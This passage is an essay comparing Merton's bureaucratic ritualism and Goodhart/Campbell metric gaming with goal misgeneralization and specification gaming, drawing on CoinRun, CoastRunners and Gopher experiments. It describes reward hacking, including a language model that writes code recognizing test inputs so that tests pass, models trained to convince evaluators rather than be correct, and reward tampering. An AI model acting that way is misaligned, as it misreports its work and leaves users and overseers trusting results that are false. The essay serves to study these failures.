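# Bureaucratic ritualism and metric gaming compared with goal misgeneralization and specification gaming

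## Ritualism, metric gaming, goal misgeneralization and specification gaming defined

Bureaucratic ritualism and metric gaming are two ways in which officials can fail the purpose of their organization. A ritualist keeps following prescribed procedure after losing sight of its purpose. A metric gamer raises a measured figure without improving what it is meant to track. In machine learning, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Specification gaming occurs when a system scores well on the stated reward or task while defeating the designer's intent. The two literatures developed separately, and their resemblance raises the question of whether sociologists and machine-learning researchers have drawn the same distinction.

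At a hypothetical benefits office for people who have lost their income, applicants must bring a utility bill as proof of address, so that nobody can claim twice. A woman applies whose house burned down the week before. She has the fire brigade's report and a letter from the shelter where she is sleeping, but the clerk turns her away because the rule requires a bill. Nobody suspects her of claiming twice, and the clerk gains nothing by refusing. At the next desk, a colleague has a target of forty closed files a week and has closed thirty-one by Friday afternoon. The colleague closes nine more without reading them and marks each one "insufficient evidence", so the weekly report shows that the target was met.

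The purpose of the office is to get money to the people entitled to it. "Purpose" here means what an organization or designer wants done. A proxy is a rule, measure or feature that stands in for the purpose and usually, but not always, agrees with it. The utility bill and the count of closed files are proxies. Both clerks satisfied a proxy and failed to serve the purpose, yet most people would describe their failings differently. The rule-keeping clerk did exactly what the instructions required, while the file-closing clerk ignored the instruction to read the files but still achieved a good count of closed files.

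The rule-keeping clerk may resemble a system that learned the wrong goal, and the file-closing clerk a system that exploits a flawed reward. The two distinctions would then match one to one. They might instead cut across each other, or all four terms might describe a single failure of proxies. Machine learning might also have no word for what the rule-keeping clerk did. Choosing among these answers requires careful definitions, because nobody coined the four terms for this comparison.

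### Ritualism and goal displacement

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave ritualism its technical sense. Merton (1938), in *Social Structure and Anomie*, wanted to explain why some societies push people into breaking rules. He separated the goals that a culture holds up to its members, of which wealth was his main example, from the norms that settle which ways of pursuing those goals are acceptable. A person can accept or drop either one. Merton set out the combinations in a table of five "adaptations":

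| Adaptation | Cultural goal | Approved means |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | accepts | accepts |
| Innovation | accepts | drops |
| Ritualism | drops | accepts |
| Retreatism | drops | drops |
| Rebellion | rejects and replaces | rejects and replaces |

In this scheme, ritualists have absorbed institutional demands too thoroughly, and they keep conforming after giving up the goal as out of reach. Innovators have absorbed the culture's emphasis on success but not the norms about how to achieve it. Merton used "innovation" for fraud and vice, though the word sounds like praise today. Several of his examples come from games, such as the wrestler who secretly disables an opponent and the poker player who deals himself four aces. He remarked that the secrecy shows that such people know the rules they are evading.

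The goals in Merton's table are the ones a culture teaches people to want for themselves, not the purposes of an employer. The file-closing clerk counts as an innovator because the clerk still wants professional success but has dropped the approved way of earning it. The table doesn't cover whether the clerk cares about getting money to claimants. Merton also meant his categories to describe how people act in particular situations, and he warned against reading them as whole personalities. The same clerk could be a ritualist about proof of address and an innovator about the weekly target.

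The bureaucrat appears only in passing in the 1938 paper, as an example of a setting where activities that began as means have turned into ends. Merton filled in the mechanism in an essay of 1940, which Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, reprinted. The mechanism is goal displacement, the process by which people come to value a means, such as following a rule, as an end. Merton's explanation begins with something an organization needs. Officials must behave predictably, and they will do so only if they feel strongly about discipline. Organizations therefore instil more of that feeling than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than its expected load. The surplus feeling then attaches itself to the details of the rules, and the aims behind them fade. Merton summarized the process in four steps:

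1. An effective bureaucracy needs officials who respond reliably and keep strictly to the regulations.
2. Their devotion turns the regulations into absolutes, and they stop seeing them as relative to a set of purposes.
3. They then adapt poorly to special conditions that the people who drew up the rules did not clearly foresee.
4. The very elements that make for efficiency in general therefore produce inefficiency in specific instances.

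Merton's explanation does not depend on officials being lazy or corrupt. He thought that pensions and promotion by seniority strengthen their attachment to rules, but he treated the attachment as sincere.

His main illustration was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen had declared that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The Department of Labor ruled that the Antarctic expedition had broken his residence by taking him out of the country. He had travelled on a ship flying the American flag, as a valued member of an American expedition, to a base called Little America in a region to which the United States had a claim. The naturalization bureau said it could not assume that Little America was American soil, because doing so would intrude on international questions outside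 its authority.

The story illustrates the third step well, since whoever wrote the residence rule almost certainly did not have polar explorers in mind. It is weaker evidence of goal displacement. Merton took it from a 1935 book by Thurman Arnold, who was quoting a newspaper report, and the report covers the bureau's ruling but not what any official felt about the rule. The bureau also had a reasonable argument, since settling questions of sovereignty in Antarctica is arguably not a naturalization office's job. An official who found the result absurd but saw no lawful way around it would have issued the same ruling as one who revered the regulation.

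Merton connected ritualism with the economist Thorstein Veblen's "trained incapacity", meaning training that worked in the past but misleads when conditions change. He borrowed an example from the critic Kenneth Burke, in which chickens learn to come running for food when a bell rings, and the farmer later rings the same bell to collect them for slaughter. The lesson was correct when the chickens learned it, but learning it well made them easier to catch. Trained incapacity differs from goal displacement because what the chickens want does not change, although Merton treated the two as parts of one process in the bureaucrat.

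### Metric gaming, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Writers on metric gaming usually start from two "laws" of the 1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the better known one at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* as the first reference to it. Central banks had begun targeting the money supply to control inflation. Each had picked the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

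Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote this wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* before sorting the different ways the collapse can happen. In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement.

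Goodhart's original sentence does not mention cheating. A statistical regularity can collapse because banks and borrowers change their behavior in honest ways once the authorities start to act on it. His later account describes something closer to gaming. Authorities that have set a target want to claim success, so they may adjust their own conduct or ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the outcome.

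The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made dishonesty central to the law he proposed in the mid-1970s. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to corrupt the social processes it is meant to monitor. The second effect matters as much as the first, because a corrupted statistic might be harmless if the work behind it went on as before.

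In one of Campbell's cases, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to specific questions on the final test. When this came out, they argued that they had met the agreed goal, which was to raise scores on that test. In another case, employment office staff rushed interviews and made poor placements when managers rated them by the number of cases handled. When managers rated them by the number of people placed, they concentrated on applicants who were easy to place and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell took this evidence seriously but conceded that most of it was anecdotal.

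Metric gaming therefore includes both false and accurate reporting. The file-closing clerk made false entries, while the employment staff who favoured easy applicants reported only real placements. Both raised the figure without serving the purpose behind it.

### Reward, training and distribution shift

In reinforcement learning, developers improve a system by rewarding desirable outputs and penalizing undesirable ones. The system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, and a program scores its actions. This score is the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats very many times.

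Reward in this sense differs from a salary or bonus, which an employee knows about and may want. A game-playing agent need not represent its reward at all, since the score acts on its weights from outside, strengthening some behaviour and weakening the rest. The designer's purpose affects training only through the score and the situations in which the agent practises. If either reflects that purpose poorly, the training algorithm has no other information that would reveal the mismatch.

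The practice situations matter because training cannot cover everything a system will later meet. A distribution is the range of situations a system encounters and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a change between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. Burke's chickens met one when the bell stopped meaning food. After a shift, some systems no longer do anything sensible. Others still act skilfully but pursue the wrong goal, as in goal misgeneralization.

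### Specification gaming

DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes specification gaming as an agent exploiting a loophole in the specification at the expense of the intended outcome. It attributes the problem to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. An algorithm that finds an unexpected way to get a high score is doing what its developers built it to do, but the score is a poorer measure of the intended outcome than they supposed.

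The classic case of specification gaming dates from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI reported on an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and the researchers assumed that a boat racing to the finish would collect them on the way. Instead, the agent found a secluded stretch where the blocks kept reappearing and circled there, hitting the same ones repeatedly while it caught fire and crashed into other boats. According to *Specification Gaming*, a personal web page that retells the story, the agent scored roughly 20% higher than human players and never finished a race.

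In a more current example, a developer asks a language model to fix a faulty program and checks the fix with automated tests. The model could find and correct the fault, or it could add a few lines that recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers. With those added lines, every test passes, but the program still fails on any input the tests leave out.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this kind of behaviour "reward hacking", which they define as finding unintended shortcuts that score well on training or evaluation objectives without fulfilling the intended goal. They say models became better at it during 2025, enough that it has begun to interfere with efforts to measure what models can do. They also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviours that the feedback process rewards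 by mistake. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

The phrase "training or evaluation objectives" covers two things that need separate names. Misspecified-reward exploitation is undesired behaviour that training strengthened because a flawed reward scored it highly. The boat is a pure example, because circling earned points during training and so became more frequent. Task gaming is cheating on a task given in the prompt, whatever in training caused the habit. A coding model that writes code only to pass the tests, without solving the problem, is gaming the task even if no reward is being computed and nothing it does will change its weights. Its developers may have accidentally rewarded similar cheating during training, or the habit may have another source,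 and the behaviour alone does not show which.

### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. The levels varied a great deal, so the agent had to learn to play rather than memorize a sequence of moves.

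The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, and going right appears to be easier to learn.

"Go right" was a guess about what the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the end wall, which had also been beside the coin in every training level. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

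They also trained agents on sets of levels that differed in how often the coin was placed randomly. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more reliably at test, and more randomization helped further. Running to the right no longer guaranteed the reward in those few levels, which was enough to separate the two goals. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the far end missed it somewhat less often than they would have if they couldn't see it, so the coin still slightly influenced their behavior.

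Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using two reward functions. Developers train an agent to maximize a reward R, the intended objective, and then deploy it in a different environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets little reward under R because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a different reward R′, the behavioural objective. In CoinRun, R rewards reaching the coin, and R′ would reward moving right.

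Almost any behaviour looks purposeful to a generous observer, so the formal definition includes a test for whether agents "act capably". It compares two probabilities of the agent's trajectory τ, the record of what it did. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would produce τ, averaged over many possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that a "device", a mechanism with fixed responses and no goal, would produce τ. A policy has misgeneralized its goal when it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

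The researchers calculated this for a small grid maze, using negative log probabilities, where a lower number means a more likely explanation. A policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. A policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so it was slightly better explained as a device. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

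"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" names two preconditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they don't guarantee the failure. Much depends on whether the proxy is easier to learn than the objective, perhaps because it involves simpler features or offers success more often. In another of the paper's games, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where finding keys was the hard part. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

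Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which gave the failure its present name, add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. The term would not apply to an agent that ran past a coin because it lacked the skill to make the jump. Under their definition, the system need not have an inner desire for the unintended goal, as long as its behaviour fits that goal and not the intended one. DeepMind (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming on the grounds that it can occur even when the developers have trained the system with a correct specification. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues also list "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation" as separate ways a model can become misaligned, and they use CoinRun as their example of misgeneralisation.

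### The ideal, design and revealed objectives

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designer wants the system to do, the design objective is the proxy the designer specifies so that the system can learn, and the revealed objective is what the system actually does. In machine learning, specification gaming arises from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralization arises from a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

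| Case | Ideal objective | Design objective | Revealed objective | Where the gap opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Finish the race quickly | Score points from green blocks | Score points from green blocks | Between ideal and design |
| CoinRun, coin moved | Reach the coin | Reach the coin | Reach the right-hand end | Between design and revealed |

Langosco and colleagues point out that a system exploiting a badly specified reward scores well on that reward, whereas a system that has misgeneralized scores poorly. For example, the circling boat kept earning points, while the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin earned nothing.

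Goal misgeneralization and specification gaming can still look identical to an observer. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand wall, because the coin was always there. Training would have gone just as smoothly. With the coin moved, this agent would also run past it to the end of the level, and it would collect its full reward for doing so. The fault would then lie in the designers' choice of reward. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a reward that works as a stand-in during training but fails in new conditions can produce failures much like goal misgeneralization. To tell the two agents apart, an investigator would need to know both the reward and the agent's behavior.

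## The view that the two pairs match one to one

The simplest answer is that sociologists and machine-learning researchers made the same distinction. Ritualism would then be goal misgeneralization, and metric gaming would be specification gaming. The clerk who turned away the woman without a utility bill had learned a rule that suited nearly every applicant, and applied it to one of the exceptions. The clerk who closed nine files unread had found an easy way to score well on a poor measure.

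Nobody appears to have defended the full one-to-one match in print. A defender would have to build the case from Merton's essays and from experiments on AI systems, with some help from writers who have compared employees with AI systems that pursue their own objectives.

### Comparisons of employees with inner optimizers

Most of these comparisons borrow an idea from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* considers what happens when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. The paper calls such a system a mesa-optimizer, and others call it an inner optimizer. The base objective is what the training process optimizes for, and the mesa-objective is what the resulting system pursues. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intentions and the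 base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

*Goal Misgeneralization* links outer misalignment with specification gaming and inner misalignment with goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues add that a system can misgeneralize its goal without explicit search, so an inner optimizer is only one possible cause of the failure.

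Bradford, in *Middle Managers as Misaligned Mesa-Optimizers*, comes closest to the one-to-one match. In a tiny company where everyone owns a meaningful share, people gain mainly by making the business more valuable. Once the company has middle managers, a person's success depends on what their manager thinks of them, and people start to gain more by claiming a share of the company's value than by increasing it. Bradford also compares a company's quantified targets to a loss function, the error score that a training process tries to reduce, and warns that they are vulnerable to Goodhart's law. The essay therefore has both halves of the match, with an inner failure in the managers and an outer failure in the targets. However, the managers play office politics to advance their careers, whereas Merton's ritualist is sincerely attached to the rules.

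Calcagni (2025), in *How business solved the human alignment problem*, compares delegating a job to training an optimizer. The job corresponds to the base objective, the probationary period to training, and ordinary employment to deployment. Employees may behave differently after probation, as an AI system may after training. This resembles distribution shift, but the misaligned employee in Calcagni's account understands the job and secretly disagrees with it. Calcagni also grants that people may not be mesa-optimizers in the strict sense, since they don't always optimize as well as they could.

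Other writers mention the two literatures together without matching their terms one to one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) discusses how hard it is to align officials with institutional purposes, and lists reward hacking and goal misgeneralization among the unsolved problems of aligning AI. A forum post, *The natural state is goodhart*, attributes bureaucracy and "Lost Purpose" to a general drift towards optimizing proxies. It also says people can experience inner misalignment by pushing up a metric with less than their full attention. On the one-to-one view, that would confuse two different failures.

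### Trained incapacity and distribution shift

Neither Bradford nor Calcagni discusses the ritualist, so that half of the match depends on Merton. His most useful idea here is trained incapacity. Wais shows in *Trained Incapacity* that Veblen coined the phrase in a 1914 book to describe businessmen. Burke later extended it to everyone and added the example of the chickens, and Merton applied it to bureaucrats.

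In Burke's example, the feedback is accurate, because the bell does signal food while the chickens are learning to run towards it. When the farmer later rings it for slaughter, they still hear it, run just as fast and arrive at the right place, so the skill they learned now leads to their deaths.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues has the same structure. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The walls varied, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it by reaching the cheese. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random, the agent found its way through the new mazes to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. During training, the corner had been as reliable a sign of cheese as the bell had been of food. In both cases, a later change separated the sign from the thing it had signalled, and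 the learner skilfully pursued the wrong one.

Merton's account of the official also includes the conditions that the machine-learning definition requires. He says that people adopt the wrong procedure when they do not recognize that conditions have changed significantly, and that the soundness of their training misleads them. His extreme case is the "bureaucratic virtuoso", who never forgets a rule and for that reason cannot help many clients. The virtuoso has lost no ability, whereas an official who muddled the forms would better match an agent that gets stuck against a wall, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability.

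Merton also blamed special conditions that the people who wrote the rules had not clearly foreseen. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about features of the world that stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic. They imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before COVID-19, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. If the assistant had learned "book a restaurant" instead of "book what she prefers", it would keep reserving tables during the pandemic, even if it knew she now preferred video calls.

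Burke's treatment of motives also supports the parallel. According to Wais, Burke thought the chickens' training was enough to explain their behavior, without supposing that they "refuse to face reality" or are trying to escape from it. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* similarly requires little about inner desires.

The chickens, however, may want food throughout and be wrong about what the bell now means. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how its environment works, and its goals to the reward function. By that division, a chicken that misreads the bell has a capability failure rather than a misgeneralized goal. A defender of the match can reply that the cheese experiment is open to the same doubt. An agent that aims for the corner and an agent that aims for cheese but expects to find it in the corner would take the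 same path, at least until the cheese came into view. The parallel holds if only behaviour counts, but if the difference between a false belief and a wrong goal matters, the chickens are a poor example of either ritualism or goal misgeneralization.

Another problem is that the researchers in the cheese experiment did not get what they wanted from training the agent, while the farmer did, since the chickens came when the bell rang. It was the chickens that the training failed. Merton's official fits better, because the organization that instilled the habit also suffers from it.

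Veblen's own businessmen fit worse than either. He described them as unable to see anything in a transaction except its immediate bearing on money. An exclusive concern with a measured quantity sounds more like the start of metric gaming than ritualism. Merton's version of trained incapacity supports the match, but Veblen's original could support either half.

### Means that become ends

Trained incapacity explains why the ritualist fails in unusual cases, but not why the ritualist would care about the rule for its own sake. Merton attributed that to goal displacement, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value" (a phrase he was quoting).

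The closest machine-learning parallel is Keys and Chests, a game in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, so keys are only a means to the reward.

The number of chests an agent can open in a maze is the smaller of two numbers, the keys (K) and the chests (C):

maximum chests opened = min(K, C)

In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so each extra key let the agent open one more chest. An agent whose goal was to collect keys, and which visited chests now and then, would have done very well. When the researchers reversed the ratio at test, any keys beyond the number of chests were useless.

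The detour to collect surplus keys even lowered the agent's return, because the standard calculation gives less weight to later rewards. The top right corner of the screen displays the keys the agent is carrying, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those, leaving the remaining chests unopened. The researchers described its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, and classed the failure as one involving "instrumental goals".

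Their explanation is that keys may be a denser signal than chests, meaning that they give the learner more frequent evidence of progress. The agent must find a key before it can open a chest, so it collects keys at least as often as it opens chests, and sooner.

A benefits clerk is in much the same position. Perhaps forty times a day, the clerk can see at once whether a file contains a utility bill. The clerk may not learn for months, if ever, whether the money reached the right person. A clerk who learns from experience will therefore get far more practice at satisfying the rule than at serving its purpose. Merton instead attributed the attachment to rules to the surplus devotion to discipline that organizations instil. The two explanations are compatible, but evidence that an agent prefers frequent feedback is not evidence for Merton's theory.

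In both accounts, pursuing the means is often sensible. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to humans, who tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected for genetic fitness. They also cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward if their designers train them on a proxy. Merton likewise thought that devotion to rules usually promotes efficiency.

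The Keys and Chests experiment reproduces the result of goal displacement more clearly than the process. In Merton's account, the rules originally served the organization's aims, and the official's attachment shifts from those aims to the rules. The experiment shows the agent's behaviour after training, but it does not show that the agent first pursued chests and later switched to keys. The agent may have collected keys from early on.

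A reward function can also treat a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. In their simple example, even a slight confusion of the two produces severe misalignment. Suppose the designers of Keys and Chests had decided that keys were obviously helpful and awarded a few points for each. An agent that hoarded keys might then score well, and its behaviour would count as specification gaming, because the designers would have confused means with ends. For the match to work, a means must have become an end and the feedback must have been correct, so that the learner made the mistake and not the designer.

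### Procedures that outlive their reason

In ritualism, people often keep performing a step after the reason for it is gone. Shah and colleagues produced a small example with Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. They wanted it to evaluate simple expressions such as j + o − 6, asking the user for the value of any letter it did not know. Their prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asked for the two values one at a time and then gave the answer.

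The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, the model generally asked for the values it needed, so it had not just memorized a routine of asking twice. With no unknowns, it still asked a question before answering. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" After the user replied that 6 was 6, it gave the correct answer, 8.

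The instructions at the top of the prompt covered this situation. They described a system that could handle expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and would give the answer once it knew all the values. The ten examples suggested something slightly different, because in each one a question came before the answer. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as querying the user at least once before answering. A clerk does something very similar when asking applicants for a date of birth that the clerk can already see on the form.

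The researchers prompted Gopher with ten examples, without using reinforcement learning or adjusting its weights for the task. The examples served as the training, and the expression with no unknowns was the new situation. Learning from examples supports the match, because officials also learn a great deal from instructions and from watching colleagues handle ordinary cases. A parallel that held only for systems trained by reward would leave out much of how people learn to follow procedures.

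In another of their experiments, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent in a simple grid world. The agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. As a precaution, it could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into it. The researchers trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

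The agent's own success, rather than any change to the grid world by someone else, removed the danger partway through the episode, and with it the reason to collect shields. The same can happen in an office when a check against fraud works so well that hardly anyone attempts the fraud, but staff go on making the check as strictly as ever. The agent's preference for shields was only partial, though, since it collected fewer than it would have if it had always preferred them to apples.

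Shah and colleagues designed both tests to bring out the failure, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little information about how often it happens in practice. The tests show that an AI system can keep following a learned procedure after the reason for it is gone, but not that this is as common in AI systems as Merton believed it to be in bureaucracies.

### Merton's card players

The other match is between the metric gamer and the specification gamer. Merton's nearest figure to the metric gamer is the innovator, who wants success but drops the approved way of getting it. Merton thought innovation flourished where people care about winning but take little satisfaction in the game itself. Players then try to win whether or not their methods are permitted. In football, for example, they might secretly punch the opposing team's star.

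A test score, a count of closed files and a reward in a video game each show how much someone or something achieved by the chosen measure, but not how. In CoastRunners, a point the boat earned by circling counted as much as a point earned on the way to the finish. Merton's poker player deals himself four aces, and they win the hand just as they would if he had been dealt them fairly. Merton thought money was especially likely to become a symbol of success separated from the rules about how to earn it, since money obtained by fraud buys the same goods as money obtained honestly.

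Merton's other card player cheats at solitaire, which Merton offered as the case in which the cult of success has become completely dominant. The poker cheat gets the other players' money, but someone who rearranges the cards in solitaire gains only the appearance of having won. A language model that adds lines to a faulty program so that it passes the tests has likewise produced the mere appearance of success, because passing them is useful only as a sign that the program works.

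Merton's card players know they are cheating, and even the one who cheats at solitaire feels a "faint twinge of uneasiness". The boat-racing agent broke no rule of its game. The scoring rules, as written, rewarded circling, and nothing in its training marked circling as forbidden. A language model that games a user's request to fix a program is closer to the card cheats, because it can at least learn from the request what the user wants.

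Falsified records are a bigger problem for this half of the match. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. The clerk who marked unread files "insufficient evidence" did something similar by feeding false entries into the weekly report. If that comparison is right, one of the plainest cases of metric gaming would belong with ritualism. A defender of the match would have to reject the comparison or limit metric gaming to cases like that of the employment staff who favoured easy applicants and reported their placements truthfully.

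### What the match predicts

If the pairs match one to one, ritualists and gamers should differ in the same way as the two kinds of AI system. Langosco and colleagues separate the AI failures by their scores on the training reward, so ritualists should do badly by the true standard when they meet new cases, and gamers should do well by a flawed standard.

| Case | What earns the score | Predicted or observed score |
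|---|---|---|
| Clerk who insists on a utility bill after the fire | Getting money to the people entitled to it | Low |
| Agent that collects spare keys | Opening chests | Lower than in training |
| Clerk who closes files unread | Closing files | High |
| Boat that circles | Hitting green blocks | High |

The match also predicts when each failure will appear. In routine cases, the ritualist should do as well as a colleague who understands what the rule is for, because following the rule serves its purpose. They should differ only when something unusual happens, such as a house fire. A metric gamer could start closing files unread in the first week, without any change in circumstances.

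The same person or system can fail in both ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can also generalize badly. This doesn't count against the one-to-one match, because Merton allowed for the same mixture in people.

The prediction about the ritualist depends on how the office judges its clerks. If supervisors check whether money reached the people entitled to it, the clerk who turned the woman away will score badly, as the match requires. If they check whether every approved file contains a utility bill, the same clerk will score perfectly. Under the test that separates the two AI failures, the refusal would then count as specification gaming.

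## The view that the two distinctions cut across each other

The clerk who turned away the woman without a utility bill can score badly or perfectly, depending on what the office rewards. On the cross-cutting view, this is because the two distinctions are based on different things. Sociologists distinguish ritualists, who have come to value the procedure, from metric gamers, who value the figure or the career that depends on it. Machine-learning researchers distinguish specification gaming, where the error is in the reward, from goal misgeneralization, where the error is in what the system learned from a correct reward. One could then know what an agent values without knowing where the error came from.

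The machine-learning half of this argument starts from a test that Langosco and colleagues give in a footnote, in which specification gaming scores high on the training reward and goal misgeneralization scores low. Applying the test requires knowing what the training reward was, because the same behavior can score high on one reward and low on another.

### One hundred claims

Suppose a clerk handles 100 claims. The rule about utility bills gives the right result in 90 of them. The other 10 come from people who are entitled to money but have no bill, such as the woman whose house burned down. The clerk values the rule for its own sake and applies it to all 100 claims, so those 10 people don't get their money.

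The office might have trained and paid this clerk in one of two ways. Under compliance pay, the clerk earns a point for each claim decided according to the rule. Supervisors reviewed many exceptional claims during training and awarded a point each time the clerk refused one. Under outcome pay, the clerk earns a point only for giving applicants what they are entitled to. In this case, the supervisors happened to review only ordinary claims during training, so the clerk deserved every point.

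| Pay scheme | Points from 90 ordinary claims | Points from 10 exceptional claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance pay | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Outcome pay | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The clerk makes the same 100 decisions and is equally attached to the rule under compliance pay and outcome pay, so a sociologist would see ritualism in both cases. A machine-learning researcher would call the compliance-pay case specification gaming, because the reward is faulty and gives the clerk a perfect score. The same researcher would call the outcome-pay case goal misgeneralization, because the reward is sound but the clerk generalized wrongly from ordinary claims.

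A score of 90 may not look poor, but it mostly reflects claims like those in training. On the new kind of claim, the clerk scores 0 out of 10. The total depends on how common such claims are. If a share *x* of the claims is exceptional, the scores out of 100 are:

compliance pay = 100

outcome pay = 100 × (1 − *x*)

After a flood that destroyed half the town's paperwork, the clerk would score 50 under outcome pay and still score 100 under compliance pay.

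Metric gaming can also arise in both ways. If the office rewards closed files, the colleague who closes nine unread scores well, and the reward is at fault. But suppose the colleague trained under a supervisor who reread every file, sent back the careless ones and gave points only for correct decisions. The colleague could close a file only by deciding it correctly, and so could have come to care about the number of closed files without ever earning an undeserved point. When the supervisor retires and nobody sends files back, the colleague starts closing them unread. This raises the number of closed files but lowers the colleague's score for correct decisions.

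| | Error in the reward | Error in the generalization |
|---|---|---|
| **Ritualism** | Under compliance pay, a clerk refuses ten exceptional claims and earns ten points | Under outcome pay, a clerk refuses the same ten claims and earns nothing for them |
| **Metric gaming** | A colleague paid for closed files closes nine unread | A colleague paid for correct decisions has learned to chase closed files, and stops reading them when the checks end |

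The one-to-one match predicts cases only in the top right and bottom left cells. The cross-cutting view matters outside a made-up office only if there are also ritualists whose organizations reward their ritualism, and systems that game a measure after receiving correct feedback.

### Organizations that reward ritualism

Merton thought that organizations reward ritualism. He described the official's career as planned in advance through promotion by seniority, salaries that rise in steps, and pensions, all designed to encourage disciplined conduct and conformity to the regulations. Officials adapt their thoughts, feelings and actions to the prospect of this career. He argued that the same incentives also make officials excessively concerned with the rules, and therefore timid and conservative.

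However, promotion by seniority is an odd reward for ritualism, because it depends on years of service. A clerk who helps the woman and a clerk who refuses her could both be promoted on the same date. The pressure to conform presumably comes from what an official could lose by making a mistake.

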